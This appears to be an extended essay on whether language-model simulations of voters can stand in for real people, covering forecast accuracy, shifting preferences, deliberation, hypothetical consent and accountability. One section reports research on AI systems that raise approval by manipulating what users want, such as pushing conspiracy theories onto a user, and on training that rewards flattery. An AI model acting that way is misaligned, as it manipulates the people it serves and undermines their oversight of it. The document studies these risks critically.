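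The Democrats then did better than the polls suggested. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, put them on track to win by about 14 points, which would make the simulation nearly 5 points too high and the polling average about 5 points too low. An earlier estimate in International Business Times' *Election Polls Got The Midterm Winner Right* (2026) had the lead at about 13, which would put the polls closer than the simulation. A single national figure is not enough to tell whether either method did well through skill or luck.

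Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares a language model's forecasts with polling averages in 14 races. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result, but it froze its forecasts five weeks before the vote. It created 1,000 simulated residents of each state and used GPT-6 Sol to predict how they would vote. The forecasts missed the margin between the parties by 8.3 points, on a measure that gives extra weight to large errors, and polling averages from the same day missed it by 6.4. The forecasts had the right winner in nine races, and the polling averages did in ten.

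Verasight's simulated voters were too Republican, by 5.7 points on average, whereas those of Jonaitis and colleagues were too Democratic. The direction of the error seems to depend on how researchers build the simulation, so an organiser cannot just subtract a known bias. Verasight's simulation was least accurate for young people, independents and those who had not voted in 2024, groups that include the people AI representatives are supposed to bring into politics.

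Human polls also had errors. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, found that five pollsters' final surveys missed the margin in close Senate races by averages of 2.1 to 7.2 points. Morris, who also co-wrote the Verasight report, attributes most of the polls' error to wrong assumptions about who would vote. Predicting whether someone would approve of a statement doesn't require such assumptions, so the midterms are an imperfect guide to generative social choice.

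### When simulated focus groups are informative

Campaigns also use focus groups, in which a handful of voters discuss an issue or a message. In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) argue that whether a party could use simulated focus groups depends mainly on the purpose. They rule out simulation altogether if the party wants to learn how voters make sense of an issue by talking to one another. Simulated participants tend to be too agreeable, drift out of character and suppress minority views, which destroys the interaction the party wants to observe.

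Novelli and colleagues think simulation can help with narrower tasks, such as comparing several versions of a slogan. For internal brainstorming, even crude simulated voters may be good enough. The more serious a mistake would be, the more data about real voters the simulation needs, and for the most important decisions real people have to confirm the result. Novelli told Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that a party should not rely on simulation to decide, for example, whether to enter an alliance. He also said that models imitate average behaviour well but are bad at imitating outliers, who can shift other people's opinions.

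This is reasoned advice based on other people's research, so it doesn't measure how often a simulated group would pick the right slogan. One of its warnings is that simulated groups cost so little that a party could keep running them until it got the result it wanted. The organiser of a predicted vote could do the same.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

Participants in the interview study gave the same answer two weeks later only 79.5 per cent of the time, so a model can't be expected to match people's answers perfectly. That rate is a natural benchmark for an AI representative, whatever the reasons for the changes.

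Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by this figure. For the interview and survey simulations, this gives 92 per cent (72.8 divided by 79.5), but predicting the most common answer for everyone would score 75 per cent on the same measure. It is more informative to measure how much of the gap between that baseline's accuracy and 79.5 the model closes. The personal data raised accuracy 13.5 points above the baseline, out of a possible 20.2, closing about two-thirds of the gap.

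A model can also score higher than the benchmark of people's self-consistency. Suppose a woman would say yes to a question on 80 per cent of occasions. Two of her answers, given independently, would agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicted yes would be right 80 per cent of the time. A model can therefore match people's self-consistency while still missing something stable about them.

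Even if a model predicts people's answers as accurately as people repeat their own, its errors may distort the total more. People's changes of answer may largely cancel out, but the poll results suggest that a model's errors often lean in the same direction.

The accuracy needed for a group decision depends on how close the vote is. Suppose a model predicts public opinion as accurately as a random sample of 49 respondents, with errors distributed in the same way. If the public is split 70 to 30, the model will almost always identify the majority. If the split is 55 to 45, it will pick the wrong side about a quarter of the time. Today's best models may therefore be accurate enough to rule out very unpopular proposals before real people vote, but not to decide a close contest. The guarantees for slates require even more accuracy because they depend on the largest error, not the average one.

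### Putting predictions on record

Generative social choice is meant to predict how particular people would judge something genuinely new, and none of these studies fully tests whether it can. Bang and colleagues used fresh polls but predicted only totals. Verasight fixed its forecasts in advance, but the choice between a Democrat and a Republican is a very familiar political question. Peng and colleagues predicted individual answers to new questions, though few of these were about collective decisions. Fish and colleagues did not check their predicted ratings of new abortion statements against real ratings.

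A better test would combine these features:

1. People outside the research team choose the questions. These range from new wordings of familiar proposals to actions that nobody has publicly discussed.
2. The researchers fix the model, the prompts and the information about each participant. They then register a prediction for every person and every question, before anyone asks the public.
3. The participants answer, and answer again two weeks later.
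4. The researchers compare the predictions with the first answers and publish the results by group, by question and by distance from the data the model had.

Registering the predictions before collecting people's answers stops researchers from trying 20 prompts and reporting only the best, and ensures that the model cannot have read the answers. Researchers should also run the same test on simpler methods, such as predicting the most common answer in a small real sample, predicting from demographics alone, and repeating the person's answer to the most similar earlier question. A model that does not predict better than the last of these methods has not been shown to extrapolate.

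The repeat survey matters most for the unfamiliar proposals. The 79.5 per cent figure comes from questions about religion, family, government and other subjects that most people have already thought about. People may be much less consistent about a proposal they have just heard of. A model might then predict their first answers poorly because they had no settled opinion.

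## What happens when preferences change

Even a perfect model would only predict the answers people give at a particular time. A decision based on those answers comes later, sometimes by months or years, and people may have changed their minds by then.

The mathematics of generative social choice assumes that preferences are static. Fish and colleagues give each person i a single rating function, u_i, whose only input is the statement, so the rating cannot depend on the date, on what the person has heard since the survey, or on what other options are available. Leike's proposal has a similar limitation, because it trains a model on deliberations that people held once and then applies the model to new questions.

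The six-person example shows what can go wrong. The slate of A and B satisfied balanced justified representation (BJR). Suppose the six people then meet to discuss the issue, and persons 2, 3 and 4 come to like the compromise, C, more and the statements that represented them less.

| Person | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
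| 6 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

Persons 2, 3 and 4 now rate C at 5 and neither A nor B above 3. Three people are enough to claim a statement, so the old slate violates BJR. Matching people to the statements differently does not help, because none of the three likes either statement on the slate. A slate now satisfies BJR exactly when it includes C.

The model made no mistake here, and the proof that Process 1 satisfies BJR is still valid, but the proof applies to the ratings people gave before the meeting. How much this matters in practice depends on how often and why people's answers change.

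### Unstable answers

Some people give different answers to the same question even when nothing relevant has happened. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked participants in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with their details in a different order.

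In the larger of the two studies, which had 52 participants, answers were about 99 per cent stable on the three pairs where nearly everyone agreed. On the three controversial pairs, people departed from their usual answer 12 to 14 per cent of the time. Only five of the 52 were consistent on all six pairs. If someone departs from her usual answer 13 per cent of the time, two of her answers to the same question will differ about 23 per cent of the time (2 × 0.13 × 0.87), which is close to the 20.5 per cent of answers that changed over two weeks in the interview study by Park and colleagues.

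Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. On one controversial pair of patients, people took an average of 9.1 seconds to give their usual answer and 13.7 seconds to give their less usual one. They also changed their answers more often when their other choices implied that the two patients had similar claims to the kidney.

If these fluctuations are random, they matter little for a large group's total. They are more of a problem for an AI representative, which has to cast one person's vote. Asking that person several times and using the most common answer would help.

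But some of the changes may not be random. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar experiment with 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated pairs about 6 to 20 per cent of the time. The study also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session to estimate how much weight they gave to eight features, such as time on the waiting list. A person's models tended to agree less when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

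These changes made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained small neural networks on each participant's choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and models were both unstable than for people whose answers and models were both stable. In three of four tests, predictions for the unstable group also got worse as participants made more choices after the training data ended.

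The hard part is deciding which changes a system should follow. Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, which would make their earlier answers a better guide, or working out what mattered to them, which would make the later ones better. Keswani and colleagues think researchers cannot tell which from choices alone, and want them to collect people's reasons too.

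A wrong guess about why someone's answer changed can reverse a prediction. One way to track changing preferences is to give recent answers more weight. Suppose someone answers yes four times and then no, and each answer counts half as much as the one after it. The last answer has a weight of 1 and the first four have a combined weight of 15/16, so the prediction is no, which is right if she changed her mind but wrong if she was distracted.

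### New information and new circumstances

Other changes have an obvious cause. Someone who supports building a nuclear reactor may turn against it after an accident at a similar reactor, or after learning how much it would cost. Her underlying values may not have changed. A model given her reasons for supporting the reactor may be able to predict her new position, because those reasons contain much more information than the fact that she ticked "support". For example, if she wanted cheap electricity, news of higher costs should make her less supportive.

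Information alone does not always change opinion much. In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish building two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. In a deliberative poll, a sample of the public answers a survey, learns about and discusses the issue, and then answers again. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) report in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* that, among panel members who took a side, support for resuming construction rose from an initial 57.0 per cent to 59.3 per cent after the panel had received presentations and study materials. More people may have changed their minds than these totals suggest, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

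### Views formed through deliberation

Discussion can have a much larger effect. James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed deliberative polling, has long argued that ordinary polls record what people think when they have hardly considered an issue. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on America in One Room, an experiment that brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019.

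The participants received briefing materials with arguments for and against 47 proposals. They discussed the proposals in groups of about 13 and questioned experts with opposing views. Before and after the event, they rated each proposal from 0 to 10 in a confidential questionnaire. The table shows how support changed on some of the proposals that had most sharply divided the parties.

| Proposal | Party | Before | After |
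|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants leave before applying to return | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Keep protections for people brought to the country illegally as children | Republicans | 36% | 61% |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
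| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | Democrats | 89% | 91% |

A control group of 844 people who did not attend answered the same questions at about the same times, and their views hardly changed, so the changes in Dallas were not just unstable answers or a reaction to the news. Democrats had become worried about the cost of some proposals, and many participants had relatives or acquaintances without legal status, whose experiences came up in the discussions. Information alone would probably not have had this effect. Fishkin and colleagues note that in earlier deliberative polls that separated information from discussion, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

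These are large numbers for anyone who wants to predict votes. A model that correctly predicted every answer about bonds for newborns in the first survey would have been wrong about at least 41 per cent of the Democrats by the end of the weekend.

It is less clear that the second survey showed what people "really" wanted. Fishkin and colleagues say that some effects later faded, and PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) says that participants went back to their old views. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* still found significant differences between participants and the control group in voting intention and voting behaviour about a year later. But an AI representative trained on a person's views straight after a deliberation might soon be voting against the views she holds by then, while one trained on her everyday views might support a proposal she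 would reject after a weekend of deliberation.

Deliberation does not always change opinion this much. In South Korea, support for finishing the reactors was 59.3 per cent before the panel's three-day session and 59.2 per cent after. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a 2024 workshop in Taiwan where participants discussed statements about AI regulation that had divided people on Polis. Only 30 per cent changed their opinion on whether the market should deal with AI's impact on industry. A designer therefore cannot turn everyday opinions into considered ones with a standard correction.

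### Preferences that depend on the question

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic cast doubt on the assumption that people have a preference before anyone asks about it. They offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of winning a small amount and the other with a smaller chance of winning more. Many people chose the safer bet when asked which they would rather play, but put a higher price on the riskier one.

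People can rank the same bets differently when they choose between them than when they price them, though the two rankings should match if people were only reporting preferences they already had. A common explanation is that people partly construct their preferences while answering, and that choosing draws their attention to the odds while naming a price draws it to the size of the prize.

Something similar could happen with statements. A person might rate a vague compromise higher than a blunt statement of her own position, yet choose the blunt statement if she could have only one. Process 1 uses ratings and the Habermas Machine uses rankings, so even if each predicted its own kind of answer perfectly, their predictions might imply different preferences for the same person.

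Preferences can also adapt to the available options. The philosopher Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Suppose a village has had no bus service for 20 years. Residents who cannot drive may have given up on travelling and say they don't much care about transport. A model that relies on these statements will predict a low rating for a new bus route, although the residents might value it highly once it existed.

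People often adapt their preferences to what seems possible. This is a problem for generative social choice, which is supposed to find options that nobody has offered. The model has to predict how people would judge such an option from what they said when it did not seem possible. Correcting for adaptation is also risky, because a designer who assumes that people secretly want buses, for example, may be ignoring what they say.

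### When the system changes people's preferences

Acting on a prediction of public opinion can also change that opinion. Suppose a model predicts that 60 per cent of a city's residents would approve of a bus lane, when the true figure is 45 per cent. The city builds the lane, people get used to it, and a year later 60 per cent approve. A follow-up survey would seem to confirm the prediction, although the prediction was wrong when the city acted on it. To discover the error, the city would have to ask residents before building the lane.

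Training a system to maximise later approval creates a further danger, because the system can raise approval by changing what people want as well as by doing what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) shows that common training methods may reward both. A reward function assigns a value to each action, much as u_i assigns one to each statement. The paper replaces the single fixed reward function with several, one for each state of mind a person might be in, and lets the system's actions move the person from one state to another.

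In the main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He does not want to see them and rates each showing at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each showing at +100. He rates being shown nothing at 0 in either state. The table adds up the ratings over two periods.

| Whose ratings count | Conspiracy theories in both periods | Nothing in either period |
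|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | −100 − 100 = −200 | 0 |
| Bob at the end | 100 + 100 = 200 | 0 |
| Bob at the time of each showing | −100 + 100 = 0 | 0 |
| Bob as he would have been without the system | −100 − 100 = −200 | 0 |

The instruction "satisfy Bob's preferences" is therefore unclear, because Bob at first wants the system to leave him alone and is later glad that it did not. If we score each showing by Bob's rating at the time, the result is a tie after two periods, and the conspiracy theories are 100 points ahead after three.

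Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible states of mind and an irreversible change between them. If the changed person would give higher ratings on average in the long run than the original person ever could, a system that maximises the ratings the person gives at each moment will bring about the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

Current systems differ in whose ratings they use. Carroll and colleagues liken recommender systems that maximise clicks to the third row of the table, because people click according to what they want at the time. Chatbot training usually relies on people's judgments of finished answers, which is closer to the second row and may reward flattery. Leike suggested training a model once on recorded judgments and then optimising for them, which is closer to the first row.

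Using the earlier preferences can hold people back, even though it looks safest. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user who endorses his own unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot might keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Using the preferences he would have had without the chatbot avoids this problem, but nobody can observe those preferences directly. It also gives up improvements that only the chatbot could have brought about, even though the purpose of therapy is to help people change.

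In Bob's case, most people would side with his earlier self. Carroll and colleagues point out that this intuition comes from the story rather than the numbers. Suppose a city closes a shopping street to cars. Residents rate the closure at −100 in the first year because they hate the disruption, and at +100 in the second because they have come to enjoy the street. The table would be the same as Bob's, but many people would now side with the residents' later selves.

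Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences count, and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be very useful. The strictest lets the system act only if every self the person could become would be at least as happy with the result as with the system doing nothing. In both examples, this would allow only inaction. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another without having solved this problem.

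For opinions on public policy, *DeliberationBench* (2026) suggests a more practical standard. It compares language models' influence on their users' views with the influence of deliberative polls on participants, which many people consider beneficial. Developers can measure this, but the benchmark is only as good as the polls' briefing materials and choice of experts. It also cannot determine how much weight people's earlier views should have.

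### Can better design solve the problem?

Lazar and Manuali make two objections to projects that rely on models to represent people. The first is that these projects treat preferences as static, because they extrapolate from an initial survey and don't let participants update their answers. Lazar and Manuali think a design with several rounds could fix this. They consider the second objection more fundamental: participants cannot change their minds by engaging with people who disagree with them. Lazar and Manuali value such engagement partly for its own sake, because it helps people see an issue from someone else's point of view.

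An organiser could respond in several ways, but only several rounds of discussion would deal at least partly with both objections.

| Repair | Can people update their views? | Can opponents change one another's minds? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people again | Yes | No |
| Give predictions an expiry date | Yes, if people then answer again | No |
| Hold several rounds of discussion | Yes | Partly or fully, depending on the format |
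| Predict considered views | No | No |

Asking people again is the simplest response, and it works whatever changed their minds. Its main drawback is the effort, since prediction was meant to avoid asking everyone. An organiser could check a sample first. Two random samples of 400 people, taken a year apart, would detect a ten-point change in support for a proposal about four times in five. But a sample would not show which of the other residents had changed their minds, so the organiser could not update those residents' AI representatives or match the residents to new statements.

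Asking again also fails when the system has influenced the answers. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he will say he wants more conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in" and warn that regular retraining may not be enough to escape it. An organiser would also need to keep people's earlier answers and compare them with the views of similar people the system had not influenced.

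**Expiry dates** would stop organisers from using old predictions indefinitely. This fits Revel and Pénigaud's view that any representation of the collective will should be questioned periodically. But it is hard to say how long a prediction should last. Answers to the uncontroversial kidney questions barely changed in two weeks, while many Democrats turned against bonds for newborns in one weekend. Events can also make a prediction obsolete before a fixed expiry date. Predictions about nuclear power, for example, should probably expire on the day of a serious accident.

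**Several rounds** would let people read a draft slate, hear objections to it and rate it again. Whether this answers the second objection depends on how much contact people have with one another. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* reports that Habermas Machine participants, who never spoke directly, often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one. They had some contact with opposing views, but much less than they would get from a weekend together in person.

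AI can also prepare people for a real discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants reflected on an issue with an AI system before discussing it in groups. Discussion brought the most extreme opinions in a group closer together in all three conditions of the experiment, most of all among those who had prepared with the AI. Their opinions did not change more overall than other participants' did, so there was no sign that the AI had steered them. Enríquez and colleagues favour this kind of role, in which AI supports people's reasoning but the participants themselves exchange arguments, update their views and decide on the conclusions. Using AI this way answers both objections, but it takes people's time and leaves much less for the model to predict.

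**Predicting considered views** is the most ambitious fix. A model would predict what people would think after learning about an issue and discussing it, rather than what they think today. Fulay and colleagues hope that shareholders' AI representatives will eventually do this.

Jang and colleagues tested the idea on the South Korean reactor poll. They created 498 simulated panel members from real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated members answered the survey, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again and then held three rounds of debate in groups of six. The researchers repeated this with six language models, including GPT-6 Sol.

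| | First survey | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel's support for finishing the reactors | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| Range across the six models | 29–89% | 34–63% | 31–49% |

All six simulations ended with a majority against the reactors, although every model knew, when asked directly, that the real panel had recommended finishing them. The smallest error after the discussion was about 10 percentage points. Simply assuming that nobody would change their mind would have been off by only 2.2 points. On this issue, the static assumption did much better than the simulated deliberation. (In Dallas it would have failed badly on bonds for newborns.)

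The simulated members did not seem to persuade one another either. When they could see only their own earlier contributions, their final support differed from that in the group debates by at most 9 points. Jang and colleagues also showed them an argument against their current position and varied its supposed source. In every model, fewer switched sides when the argument was attributed to a fellow participant than when it had no named source. When it was presented as their own earlier contribution, 81 to 93 per cent switched.

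The test was hard because the models were given only five facts about each person, while the real panel spent three days with experts and moderators. Simulations based on long interviews might do better. But even a perfect forecast would not answer either of Lazar and Manuali's objections, because the people would still not have updated their views or met anyone who disagreed with them. They might not even recognise the predicted opinion as their own. Jang and colleagues see more promise in using simulated debates to bring out arguments for people to consider, though they have not yet tested whether those arguments reflect the range of views real people hold.

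## Who answers for a decision drawn from past preferences

If a model could predict exactly how every resident of a town would vote in tomorrow's referendum, the council could cancel the vote, act on the prediction and get the same result for much less money. Any loss to the residents would be hard to see at first.

Authorisation is an act by which people give someone the right to decide for them, and these residents have not given anyone that right. It may also be unclear who is accountable. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to the people it binds, and their power to sanction those responsible or reverse the decision. A better model cannot secure authorisation or accountability, but the institutions that use it might, and much of the dispute is about what they would have to do.

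### Likeness without an appointment

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished four views of representation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists as formalistic, descriptive, symbolic and substantive. The formalistic view is about authorisation and accountability, or how representatives get the job and how they answer for what they do in it. On the descriptive view, representatives should be like the people they represent. On the substantive view, they should act for those people by serving their interests. (The symbolic view, on which a monarch can represent a nation, matters less here.)

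The strongest feature of AI representatives is their likeness to the people they represent, because developers build them to give the answers a particular person would give. But likeness does not give a representative the authority to act for someone. A polling station would not let a woman's identical twin vote in her place, even if the twin shared all her political opinions. Authority does not require likeness either, since the woman can appoint a lawyer who has nothing in common with her.

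Acting for someone can require voting differently than she would. A citizen who misunderstands a pension reform may vote against her own interests, and a representative that copied her vote would serve her badly. Fulay and colleagues hope AI representatives will eventually cast better-informed votes for shareholders, which would be closer to acting for them.

Politicians also predict what voters will approve. A councillor may support a new swimming pool because she expects voters to like it once it opens, whatever they think of it now. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge calls this anticipatory representation. The councillor probably has worse data than a language model would, but voters can remove her at the next election if she guessed wrong. A council that used a model to make the same guess and then stood for re-election would be doing something familiar. The prediction becomes a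 new kind of authority only if nobody has to face the voters afterwards.

In *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, Mansbridge describes an arrangement in which people choose a representative who already shares their aims. They then rely less on monitoring and punishment, and accountability mostly takes the form of explanations. An accurate AI representative partly fits this model because it shares a person's aims by design, but the person still has to select it and be able to hold it to its explanations. If a councillor says she opposed a swimming pool because of its cost, voters can remind her of that when she supports an expensive road. Revel and Pénigaud doubt that this works with language models, which can produce plausible reasons for almost anything. They acknowledge that people also rationalise their choices, but an official can be held to the principles she professes.

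### Consent that nobody gave

A council that acted on a prediction could tell residents that they would have agreed if it had asked them. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent. The best-known objection comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. John Rawls had defended two principles of justice by arguing that people would choose them if they did not know their own talents, tastes or convictions. Dworkin replied in *The Original Position* that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

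In one of Dworkin's examples, two poker players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand. The other refuses because he is about to win, although before the game he would have agreed to a rule that such hands be abandoned. Dworkin thinks the rule may well be fair because it is sensible, but that the agreement the second player never made adds nothing to the case for it.

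In another example, the owner of a painting does not know its value on Monday and would have sold it for $100. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. It would clearly be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that he would have agreed to on Monday. If he had signed a contract on Monday, there would be a reason to hold him to it, even though he had misjudged the painting's value.

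Votes resemble contracts in this respect. If residents vote for a swimming pool that then loses money, their vote is a reason for them to share the cost, but a prediction that they would have voted for it is not. The painting example also shows why outdated preferences make the problem worse, since a council would be enforcing on Wednesday what people would have accepted on Monday.

The reason someone would have agreed also matters. Dworkin imagines a player who would have accepted an unwelcome rule only because he badly wanted to play. Similarly, a resident might rate a compromise highly because she believes the council will otherwise do nothing. Even if a model predicted her rating perfectly, the rating would be little evidence of whether the compromise was fair to her.

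Dworkin allows an exception that is more favourable to prediction. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think he would consent to a transfusion, that helps to justify giving it even if the man later objects, perhaps because he has changed his religion. The man was inclined to consent at the time, so he lost nothing by not being asked. A prediction of how real residents would vote tomorrow is closer to this case than to Rawls's imaginary choosers.

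But the council, unlike the doctor, can ask the people it is deciding for. The patient would also have agreed to what the doctor did, whereas in a vote some people lose. If the model predicts a result of 60 to 40, the council cannot tell the 40 per cent that they would have consented to the outcome, because it has just predicted that they would vote against it. At most it can tell them that they would have consented to the procedure of replacing their votes with a model's predictions. The council would have to predict that separately, and the consent would still be hypothetical.

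The best reply to Dworkin is that hypothetical consent can help justify a rule without binding anyone. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, notes that several defenders of social contract theories hold this view. She argues that Dworkin's objection does not apply to theories that use hypothetical consent to justify moral principles. Hardly anyone thinks the duty not to harm others applies only to people who have agreed to it, so hypothetical consent need not bind as a real agreement does. Stark also defends the political versions of these theories, given a certain view of how a state's legitimacy relates to its citizens' duty to obey.

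On this approach, a prediction is evidence of whether a decision is reasonable. If a model predicts that most drivers, most cyclists and most shopkeepers would approve of a street plan, the plan is probably reasonable. Dworkin could accept this, since he agrees that the reasons people would have had for agreeing to a rule may be good reasons for the rule.

But the theories Stark defends support predictions less than they might seem to. They use idealised people to remove irrelevant influences on the choice, while a language model is meant to predict real people's answers, including their prejudices and misunderstandings. The political theories are also mostly about general principles. Stark points out that many laws, some incompatible with one another, could all be consistent with a principle that permits private property. Hypothetical consent might therefore justify a principle that towns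 should provide public leisure facilities, but it would not settle whether a particular town should have a swimming pool or a sports hall.

### Tracing one wrong decision

People most need accountability when a system gets something wrong. Suppose the town can afford to keep only its pool or its sports hall. The council hires a firm to predict the residents' votes from an earlier survey, and the firm uses a language model that another company trained. The system predicts that 52 per cent would keep the hall, so the council closes the pool. But 55 per cent would have voted for the pool. The model underestimated how much the pool mattered to older residents, who had given short answers in the survey.

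| | Can they explain the decision? | Can anyone sanction them? | Can they reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents who took the survey | Only their own answers | No, and they did nothing wrong | No |
| Company that trained the model | How it trained and tested the model, but probably not why it misjudged these people | Customers can leave or perhaps sue | No |
| Firm that designed the process | The prompts, the voting rule and its own tests | The council can end its contract | It can rerun the process but cannot reopen the pool |
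| Council | Why it relied on the prediction | Voters can remove councillors | Yes, unless it has demolished the pool |

Everyone involved has an excuse. The residents answered honestly, the company had never heard of the pool, the firm had disclosed its error rate, and the council did what people seemed to want. Leike foresaw a version of this problem in his proposal for simulated deliberations, where nobody would be to blame for a bad decision.

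The council is the only party that could explain the decision, face sanctions for it and reverse it. But it can answer for the decision only if it was free to reject the prediction. If the law had required it to close whichever facility lost, voters would be punishing councillors for a closure the councillors could not have prevented. Making a prediction binding can therefore remove responsibility from the people best placed to answer for the decision.

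Even a council that was free to choose might explain its decision poorly. If it told residents "The model predicted that you wanted this", it would be explaining why it trusted the model, but residents also need to know why the hall was a better choice than the pool. Councillors would have to defend that choice on grounds such as cost and the number of users, which they could not do if they had never considered them.

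Nobody has to hold the model itself responsible for a decision. Revel and Pénigaud draw on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argued that organisations such as companies, churches and unions can answer for their decisions if they maintain a coherent position that others can hold them to. A council or a firm can do this. The danger is that each attributes the decision to the model, which cannot answer for it in their place.

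### Disputing a prediction

When a council acts on a model's prediction of what residents would approve, and a resident says "I would not have voted for that", there is no ballot to check, whereas an election can be recounted. The council can reply that she only says so because she lost, or that she has changed her mind since the survey, and she cannot prove otherwise. If the model was meant to predict her considered view, even sincere disagreement today is no evidence of an error.

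Correcting individual predictions may not show whether the decision was right either. Suppose a model predicts 1,000 votes, with 520 in favour and 480 against, and is right about 90 per cent of the people. About 100 predictions are then wrong. If the people wrongly counted as supporters outnumber those wrongly counted as opponents by 21, the true result is 499 to 501 and the proposal should have failed. But if 30 residents prove that the model wrongly counted them as supporters, they have not shown that the proposal should have failed, because errors in the other direction may cancel these out. To find out, the council would have to ask everyone, which the prediction was meant to avoid.

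Lazar and Manuali consider this opacity especially damaging because democracy has to give losers a reason to accept defeat. Everybody can understand how the ballots in a majority vote led to the result, but they argue that a language model has no explicit rule to inspect and would probably produce a different outcome on a second run. They also point out that nobody can guarantee the result was free of outside influence or the model's own bias.

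This is only partly true of generative social choice. Process 1 is an explicit rule, and anyone with the statements and the predicted ratings could check which statements it should have selected. The predictions and the drafting are harder to check. Fish and colleagues had GPT-4o write statements at a temperature of 1, which makes the output partly random, so the same survey answers could produce a different slate if the process were run again.

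Randomness is not always a problem, since many countries choose jurors by lot and citizens' assemblies use lotteries. But observers can check that the organisers of a lottery draw only once, whereas organisers using a language model could rerun it in private until they liked the result. They could reduce suspicion of this by announcing the model, the prompts and the randomness settings in advance, then publishing every draft with its predicted ratings. Participants may also sway such systems by adjusting what they write, which gives losers another reason to distrust the result.

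Publishing everything would still not show why the model predicted a rating of 2 instead of 4 for a particular person. Revel and Pénigaud see this as a basic difference from voting. A voter decides how her opinion will count when she marks the ballot, while a resident who writes three paragraphs relies on the model to turn them into a number. Revel and Pénigaud think the rules for transferring power must be clear to everyone, and that everyone must know they are.

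Simpler models would make predictions easier to dispute. If a virtual democracy system recorded that a woman gave heavy weight to the distance between a shop and a food bank, she could see the figure and say it was wrong. Fulay and colleagues cite the legal scholar Brandon Garrett, who favours "glass box" systems that disclose their criteria so that people can contest errors. But such systems usually need a fixed list of features, so they cannot easily do what makes language models useful, which is to evaluate newly written statements.

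### What the participants' check restores

Fish and colleagues anticipated many of these objections. Their answer begins with explicit axioms and tested components, which give the losing side something specific to challenge. A group that feels left out can name the statement it wanted, count that statement's supporters and compare their ratings with what balanced justified representation (BJR) requires. A group that is too small to qualify can at least learn that this is why it lost.

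In the final safeguard, which Fish and colleagues call "trust, but verify", participants vote on the slate and on one another's statements. A single violation of BJR blocks the slate.

Suppose 100 residents take part in a process about housing that produces a slate of five statements. One resident has written that the town should build on the old railway yard and nowhere else. In the vote, 22 people rate this statement 5 and their assigned statements 4 or lower. They have a legitimate complaint, because 20 people are enough to claim a statement. The organisers can try matching people to the slate differently, but if every matching leaves some group with a complaint, the slate fails.

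If the organisers then fall back on the statements people voted on, Process 1 can always find a slate that satisfies BJR. The list of statements is finite and the ratings are real, so the generative query becomes a search for the best statement on the list. This requires no language model, and anyone could repeat the calculation.

This answers several of the objections well. Real votes replace predictions when the slate takes effect, participants no longer have to argue about what they would have thought, and a bad prediction cannot override their ratings. Fish and colleagues conclude that "the voters, not machines, have the final word".

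But the voters make the final decision only on whether the slate violates BJR. Even if everybody dislikes all five statements, the slate passes unless at least 20 people agree on something better and a participant has written it down. Voters cannot reject the slate for being badly written, or because they would rather leave the decision to someone else. Organisers could fix this by also asking participants whether to adopt the slate.

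The organisers also keep a good deal of power over who can complain, because BJR does not determine how many statements a slate should have. The 22 supporters of the railway yard are a large enough group if the slate has five statements, but if it has four, a group needs 25 members and they could be ignored. The organisers should preferably choose the number before seeing the residents' opinions.

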